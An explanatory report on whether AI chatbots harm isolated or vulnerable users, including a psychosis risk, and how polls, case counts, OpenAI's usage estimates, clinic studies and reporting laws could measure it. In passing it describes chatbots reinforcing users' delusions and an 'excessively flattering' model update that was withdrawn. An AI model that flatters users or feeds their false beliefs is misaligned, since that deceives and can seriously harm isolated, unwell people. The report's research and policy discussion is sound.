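Advice to talk to a person instead of a chatbot assumes that a person is available. Verasight's *Most Americans who use AI chatbots for mental health have someone else* reports a September 2025 poll of 353 adults. Most said they would have friends, family or a therapist to talk to about their mental health, but 17.5% said they would have nobody else. That share rose to about one in five when respondents who said they did not use chatbots for mental health were excluded. According to research that Hopelab cites, young people with mental health problems are most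 likely to turn to AI if they face barriers to care.

Users report more benefit than the public expects. Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (2026) found that more Americans expect chatbots to hurt than help these users. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026) gives the figures as 39% and 19%. But in Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026), 10% of respondents said that chatbots had eased their loneliness and 5% said that chatbots had worsened it. Since 40% had never used one, this is about 17% and 8% of users. Most other users noticed no change.

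About 53% of the students in the Belgian survey found chatbots helpful for their mental health, and 14% found them unhelpful. For a few people the benefit may be much larger. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a study in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from killing themselves.

These reports can't show how people would have fared without a chatbot, and someone who has become seriously unwell is unlikely to answer a poll. Feeling cared for is also different from being less lonely. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, people with closer relationships to a chatbot felt much more connected and cared for, but closeness was only weakly associated with loneliness. Even so, an hour of comfort may be worth having for someone who would otherwise speak to nobody. But this person also has nobody to question a strange belief or notice that they haven't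 slept for a week, so the people who benefit most from a chatbot may also be at the greatest risk of harm from it.

Warnings aimed at particular groups could also cause harm. According to the social defeat hypothesis, migrants' risk of psychosis may come partly from being treated as outsiders, so a campaign that stigmatises them as prone to chatbot-related psychosis might slightly increase that risk. The warning would also be inaccurate in a place like Valencia, where minorities had no clear excess of psychosis. Because the evidence concerns people's circumstances, it is better to ask whether someone has company than to rely on their ethnicity.

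Patients may hide their chatbot use if others react with alarm, and many already say little about it. In the survey by Bernaerts and colleagues, 35 of the 42 students who had received psychological treatment had not told their therapist about their conversations with chatbots. In Gavin's *AI chatbots spark mental health concerns, including psychosis risk*, Taylor advises relatives to ask questions without judging, because a person developing psychosis may already feel that the family is against them. Relatives might then offer mild counterarguments or suggest comparing the answers of different chatbots. Taylor reserves forceful intervention for cases where someone is in danger.

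Clinicians could avoid singling anyone out by asking all their patients about chatbots. Specific advice is also easier to justify than a general warning. For example, telling a patient never to change a dose on a chatbot's recommendation addresses a serious danger and still leaves the patient free to use the chatbot for company.

### Ranking by evidence and by possible harm

The table gives each group two rankings, one for how strong the evidence is that chatbots have harmed its members, and one for how much harm chatbots could do to each user if the relative effect were the same for everyone.

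| Rank | Strength of evidence | Possible harm to each user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In or near a first episode | Established psychotic disorder |
| 2 | Established psychotic disorder | In or near a first episode |
| 3 | Late teens and twenties | Autistic people |
| 4 | Migrants and minorities with few neighbours of their background | Migrants and minorities with few neighbours of their background |
| 5 | Older people living alone | Late teens and twenties |
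| 6 | Autistic or socially anxious people | Older people living alone |

People in or near a first episode of psychosis rank first by strength of evidence because they appear in hospital records, case reports and a survey of chatbot use, though even this evidence is weak. Young adults rank third because most of the evidence about them concerns the same patients. The order of the last three groups is close to a guess, since nobody has shown that chatbots caused psychosis in any of them.

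The ranking by possible harm orders the groups by their ordinary risk of psychosis or relapse, giving relapses and first episodes equal weight. Autistic people rank much higher here than in the ranking by evidence, which justifies further study but not a public warning. The ranking omits socially anxious people because their ordinary risk is unknown. Migrants and minorities would rank last in a city with rates like Valencia's.

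Young adults would rank first by number of new cases, rather than by risk to each user. Each faces a small risk, but there are many of them, they use chatbots for company more than any other age group, and they already account for a large share of first episodes.

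## What population-level monitoring could show

Even if chatbots doubled the risk of psychosis among their heaviest users, a region's yearly count of new cases would probably not show it. The extra cases would be few compared with normal yearly variation, and health records rarely show who uses a chatbot. Researchers could learn more, and much sooner, by asking several hundred new patients about their chatbot use and social contact.

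### Counts of new cases

Suppose a region has 1.4 million residents aged 18 to 64. In *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019) pooled studies of this age group and estimated 26.6 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 people a year (22.0 to 31.7). At that rate, the region would have about 372 new cases a year. If cases occur independently, the standard deviation of the yearly count would be about 19, the square root of the expected count.

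Suppose 5% of residents use chatbots heavily and that this doubles their risk. That would add about 19 cases a year, which is no more than ordinary chance variation. Even if researchers knew the old rate exactly, they would have only about a one in six chance of finding a statistically significant rise in a single year.

In practice, researchers also have to estimate the old rate. The table shows how many years of counts they would need, both before and after heavy use began, for an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

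| Share of residents who use chatbots heavily | Extra cases a year | Years of counts needed before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 17 |
| 10% | 37 | 4.4 |
| 20% | 74 | 1.2 |

Monitoring would take less time in a larger population. If 5% of adults were heavy users, one year of data before and one year after would be enough in a population of about 24 million adults.

These calculations are optimistic because incidence also changes for other reasons. In Ontario, the incidence of psychotic disorders among people aged 14 to 20 rose from 62.5 to 99.7 per 100,000, according to the University of Ottawa's *More Ontarians are being diagnosed with psychosis*. HealthDay's *Incidence of psychotic disorders higher in more recent birth cohorts* (2026) reports that this rise occurred between 1997 and 2023, and that rates were stable or falling among people aged 21 to 50. ChatGPT was available for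 only about the last year of that period. The rise averaged 1.8% a year, so three more years of the same trend would add more cases than chatbots do in the 5% example.

Changes in how health services count cases can have an even larger effect. Some studies use population registers, which cover all contacts with a health system, while others count people who attend particular services for the first time. The 2019 review by Jongsma and colleagues found that the rate of non-affective psychosis was nearly ten times as high in register studies as in first-contact studies, although the confidence interval ran from 2.7 to 32. A region that switched to register counts while chatbots were spreading could appear to have an epidemic of psychosis.

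The EU-GEI study avoided much of this problem. Between 2010 and 2015, Jongsma and colleagues used comparable methods in all 17 areas and confirmed diagnoses with a standard checklist. Repeating the study in the same places would let researchers compare rates before and after chatbots. But though the first round had 2,774 cases, a second round of the same size would have slightly less than an even chance of detecting the 5% rise in the example.

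### Emergency records and repeated surveys

Emergency departments see people during a crisis, so their records could show a sudden change sooner than yearly statistics. These records also include relapses, which counts of first episodes leave out. However, the numbers in one region are small. If a safer model removed all the extra risk in the 5% example, first episodes would fall from about 7.5 a week to 7.2. Researchers would need national records covering many months to detect a drop that small, and they would have to separate the effect of chatbots from other causes of psychosis, such as drugs.

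Surveys can measure chatbot use, isolation and psychotic experiences in the same people. Buck and Maheux measured chatbot use and psychotic experiences, and could have measured isolation by adding the six questions of the Lubben scale. Suppose a survey of 10,000 adults includes 500 heavy users, and 10% of the heavy users have had psychotic experiences in the past year, compared with 5% of everyone else. The survey would have about a 95% chance of detecting this difference. But if one in ten heavy users were isolated, the survey would include only 50 of them, too few to compare reliably with the other heavy users.

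Repeating the survey every year could show whether the difference grows as chatbots change. It would not show what caused the difference unless researchers also followed the same people over time. Surveys also tend to miss people who are in hospital or too unwell to answer.

### OpenAI's weekly estimate

Companies have the most detailed records of chatbot use, but they decide what to publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of a psychotic or manic emergency. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, which implies about 560,000 people a week showing such signs.

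Psychosis was common long before chatbots. Moreno-Küstner, Martín and Pastor (2018), in *Prevalence of psychotic disorders and its association with methodological issues*, reviewed 73 studies and found that a median of 3.89 in every 1,000 people had a psychotic disorder at a given time, more than five times OpenAI's percentage. If ChatGPT's users resembled the people in those studies, about 3.1 million of them would have a psychotic disorder even if chatbots had never harmed anyone.

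The two figures measure different things, so the lower percentage doesn't show that chatbots are safe. Many people with a psychotic disorder have few symptoms in a given week, and some who are very unwell don't mention their symptoms to ChatGPT. OpenAI's figure also includes mania, which can occur without psychosis.

Most of the 560,000 are unlikely to be new cases. At the incidence reported in the 2019 review, about 4,100 of 800 million people would develop a psychotic disorder each week. The rest of OpenAI's total must be mainly people with continuing illness, people with other conditions, and false positives.

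False positives are likely when a program searches for something rare. Suppose that 300 of every million weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania. If OpenAI's system finds 240 of them and wrongly flags 460 other people, it will flag 700 people, or 0.07% of users. About two-thirds of those flags would be wrong, even though the system correctly cleared more than 99.9% of the people without signs. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to find enough of the real cases, but it did not publish the error rates that outsiders would need to correct the estimate.

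False positives could also make heavy use look dangerous. If each harmless message has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being falsely flagged for psychosis, someone who sends 10 messages a week has a 0.01% chance of being flagged that week, and someone who sends 1,000 has a 1% chance. Heavy users would then seem to show signs of psychosis 100 times as often, even if they were no more likely to be ill.

The weekly figure also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. If the same people showed signs every week, the yearly total would be 560,000, but if different people did each week, it would be about 29 million. The true number is presumably in between.

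The estimate also has no comparison group. OpenAI did not report how often similar people who don't use ChatGPT show such signs, or whether the signs became more common after a particular model appeared. It warned that later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones because its methods will change. The company could make them comparable by running the same version of its detection system on old and new conversations.

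OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. This category bears more directly on isolation because it is meant to identify attachment that comes at the expense of real relationships. Some people are in both this group and the one with possible signs of psychosis or mania, but OpenAI did not say how many. If the two were unrelated, we would expect about 840 people in both. A much larger number would suggest a connection, although people who send many messages have more chances to be flagged for both.

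A better approach would be to invite a random sample of users to complete the Lubben scale and, with their permission, compare their answers with their usage. OpenAI and MIT have already combined a user survey with an analysis of conversations, so this is technically feasible.

### Donated chat logs and incident reports

Donated chat logs can show whether the user or the chatbot introduced an idea, and whether conversations continued through the night. They can't show how common delusions are, because people who have been harmed have more reason to donate. Researchers would also need, for comparison, logs from equally heavy users who stayed well, which *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* lacked.

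López González's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a planned study by the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanford University that would compare mentally ill patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment. If the medical records date the first symptoms accurately, the study could show whether those symptoms came before heavy chatbot use. The researchers would learn much more about isolation if they also asked patients how many people they saw before they became ill.

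Incident reports can quickly warn of a new kind of harm, as reports of drug side effects do. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 accounts, 95 from users and 90 from people who knew them. Parents, siblings and children wrote 40 of the second-hand accounts, and partners wrote 27. Isolated users have fewer people who could write on their behalf, and someone who is still deluded may not recognise there is anything to report.

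The most common reason for chatbot use in these accounts was companionship, at 20.0%. We can't tell whether this is unusual without knowing how many unharmed users also wanted company. Many details are also missing. For example, only 64 of the accounts included how long the person had used chatbots.

Sources also differ in the people and harms they record. Only 32.4% of the accounts mentioned previous mental illness, whereas nearly all the patients with worsened psychosis in the Vanderbilt records had taken psychiatric medication. Some relatives may not have known the person's history, and people with such a history are more likely to be seen in hospital. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* found that suicidal thoughts and behaviour were the most commonly reported outcome in the press. In the Danish record search, delusions were the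 most common problem.

Combining these sources would require an agreed definition of a case. Otherwise, one hospital might count any delusion about ChatGPT, while another counted only delusions that seemed to worsen after heavy use. *An Echo Chamber of One* recommends agreeing on a definition through a Delphi process, in which experts answer questions in several rounds and revise their answers after seeing what the others said. The participants would include psychiatrists, AI researchers and people who have experienced the problem.

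### Case-control studies and cohorts

The quickest way to test for a large effect would be a case-control study in early-intervention services, which treat people having a first episode of psychosis. Researchers would compare new patients with other residents of the same area, asking both groups about their chatbot use and social contact before the patients fell ill.

If 5% of residents used chatbots heavily and this doubled their risk, about 9.5% of new patients would be heavy users. Researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with about 510 patients and 510 other residents. The region of 1.4 million people would have that many new patients in 16 months, although some would refuse to take part. Detecting the same effect from yearly counts would take 17 years of data from before heavy use began and 17 from after. Testing whether isolation changes the effect would require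 several times as many patients, so services in different regions would need to work together.

Some clinics have begun asking patients about chatbots. Gavin reports that Taylor does, and that the early-psychosis clinic he runs with colleagues belongs to a national network. If every clinic in the network asked the same questions, the network could provide patients for such a study.

The main weakness of this design is its reliance on memory. Patients looking for an explanation may remember more chatbot use than healthy people do, but dated chat histories could help correct this. Researchers should also ask how isolated patients were at least a year before their first symptoms, since people often withdraw as they become ill. Isolated residents may be less likely to volunteer for the comparison group, which would make isolation look more strongly linked to psychosis than it is.

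A cohort study could measure isolation before people start using a chatbot for company, so it would not rely on participants' memories. In the general population it would have to be very large, because psychosis is rare, but it could be much smaller among people at clinical high risk. If 13.8% of light chatbot users in this group developed psychosis within a year, and heavy use multiplied that risk by 1.5, a study of about 930 people, half of them heavy users, would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Most people who develop psychosis never attend a high-risk clinic beforehand, so the result might not apply to them.

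Using existing cohorts could save time. UK Biobank measured isolation long before ChatGPT existed, so chatbots cannot have caused the isolation it recorded. Researchers could now ask its participants about chatbot use and follow their health records. But nearly all of them are now over 55, so a cohort of people in their teens and twenties would be more useful.

Researchers could also link chatbot accounts to health records with users' consent. Nordic registers would be especially valuable because they record who lives in each household as well as who receives treatment. But requiring consent could bias the results, since people who believe a company is spying on them are unlikely to share their chat history.

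### Model changes as natural experiments

When a company changes its chatbot, researchers can compare users' health before and after. Because users don't choose the date, a sudden change in their health is less likely to reflect who decided to use a chatbot. *Changes in Incident Schizophrenia Diagnoses Associated With Cannabis Use Disorder* (Myran, Pugliese and colleagues, 2025) examined diagnoses after cannabis legalisation, which also happened on a known date. Medical records can include a diagnosis of cannabis use disorder, but heavy chatbot use has no equivalent diagnosis.

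Possible dates include May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, and April 2025, when it withdrew the excessively flattering update. That update was available for only a few days, probably too short a time to affect hospital statistics. The GPT-5 update of October 2025 is more promising because OpenAI estimated that it reduced unsatisfactory replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65%, compared with the version released in August.

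A before-and-after comparison would still be weak, because OpenAI had also recently added reminders to take breaks and expanded access to crisis hotlines. Users of another company's chatbot could serve as a comparison group. If psychotic emergencies fell among ChatGPT users but not in that group, the changes at OpenAI would be a more plausible explanation than the season or a change in hospital practice. This would require hospitals to record which product each patient used. At Vanderbilt, Bergson and colleagues found ChatGPT named in only 15 of the 28 cases in which chatbot use seemed to have worsened psychosis.

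Laws can create similar opportunities. In September 2026, California's governor signed a set of bills to protect children online, including limits on chatbot sessions, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. Researchers could compare teenagers in California with those in states without limits. Psychosis would be too rare for most such studies to examine, but they could measure sleep, time with friends and psychotic experiences.

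### Questions for clinics and surveys

Clinics and surveys could compare their results more easily if they asked the same questions. Shah and Morrin suggest asking which models a patient uses, why and how often, and how that use affects work and relationships. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that harm arises when a person's vulnerabilities combine with the way they use a chatbot and with the chatbot's own flaws. Asking only about hours of use would miss most of these factors.

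A minimum set for studying isolation might cover the topics in this table.

| Topic | What to ask | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Which chatbots do you use, including assistants such as ChatGPT? | Most people who use chatbots for company use assistants |
| Amount | How many hours a day, and how often late at night? | Lost sleep may cause harm whatever the chatbot writes |
| Purpose | Do you use it for company, emotional support or practical tasks? | The same number of hours can involve very different use |
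| Timing | When did this use begin, and when did any unusual experiences begin? | Early symptoms may lead to heavy use |
| Contact | The six Lubben questions, for now and for a year before any symptoms | Separates earlier isolation from recent withdrawal |
| Loneliness | How often do you feel lonely? | People can be lonely without being isolated |
| Disagreement | Have you told anyone else about these ideas, and did they object? | Tests the proposed link between isolation and stronger beliefs |
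| Other causes | Have you changed your medication, taken drugs or slept badly? | Each can bring on psychosis or a relapse |

Clinicians could begin by asking which chatbot a patient uses and why, and ask the remaining questions only if the patient uses chatbots heavily or for company. *The Parallel Consultation* recommends recording AI use as a searchable item in the patient's chart. Researchers could then count patients who said they did not use chatbots, whereas a search for "ChatGPT" finds only patients whose clinicians happened to mention it.

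### Reporting laws

Several American states now require companion chatbot companies to publish information about users in crisis, but the laws focus on suicide. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies to report yearly to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from 1 July 2027. The reports must state how many times the company referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year and describe its procedures for dealing with suicidal thoughts. The office will post the data online.

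The law limits these reports to the listed information, which does not cover psychosis, hours of use or the number of users. Without the number of users, nobody can calculate a referral rate. If referrals doubled, the cause could be more distress, more users or a more sensitive detection system.

*Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) describes similar laws in Oregon and Washington that take effect on 1 January 2027. Both require companies to publish how many crisis referrals they make, but the figures may not be comparable. Washington's law counts eating disorders among the self-harm cases that companies must detect. Oregon's law covers only products that remember users, ask unprompted questions about emotional topics and sustain personal conversations. California's law defines the products it covers more broadly and may include general-purpose assistants.

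MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists 11 states with companion chatbot laws by mid-2026. All the laws require a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and Connecticut and Rhode Island extend this to threats of violence. The report describes no requirement to count users with signs of psychosis.

Legislators could make the reports much more useful by requiring them to include the number of active users, the distribution of time spent, and the error rates of any detection system. Requiring a count of psychotic symptoms would be premature while experts still disagree about what to count.

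### Privacy and control of the data

Chat histories can contain confessions, medical details and the secrets of friends who never agreed to take part in a study. Removing names gives limited protection, because a long conversation can identify someone through their job, town and family. Researchers studying isolation often don't need the text. A company could calculate how many hours each consenting user spends chatting and how much of that is late at night, then send only those numbers to a secure centre that holds the users' health records.

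Studies done without consent can include people whom consent-based studies miss, but they can also intrude on everyone they include. Bergson and colleagues had an ethics board's permission to search existing medical notes without asking each patient. Using private chatbot conversations this way is harder to justify, because users didn't write them for a doctor or researcher.

Sarma, who is involved in the UCSF and Stanford study, told López González that companies might use warning signs in chat logs to restrict access or alert a child's parents. With the error rates in the earlier example, about two-thirds of the alerts would be mistaken. Users who feared an alert might hide their symptoms or move to another chatbot. An isolated adult might have nobody for the company to alert, and restricting access could take away their main source of conversation.

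If a chatbot company were sold or went bankrupt, its users' conversations could pass to an owner they had never agreed to share them with. Excluding minors' accounts from the sale would protect their privacy, but it could make harm to teenagers harder to study if the company then deleted those records.

Users could export their own chats and donate them to a university, which would let them choose what research the chats are used for and withdraw later. Few severely isolated people are likely to hear about such a project unless clinics or chatbot companies invite them.
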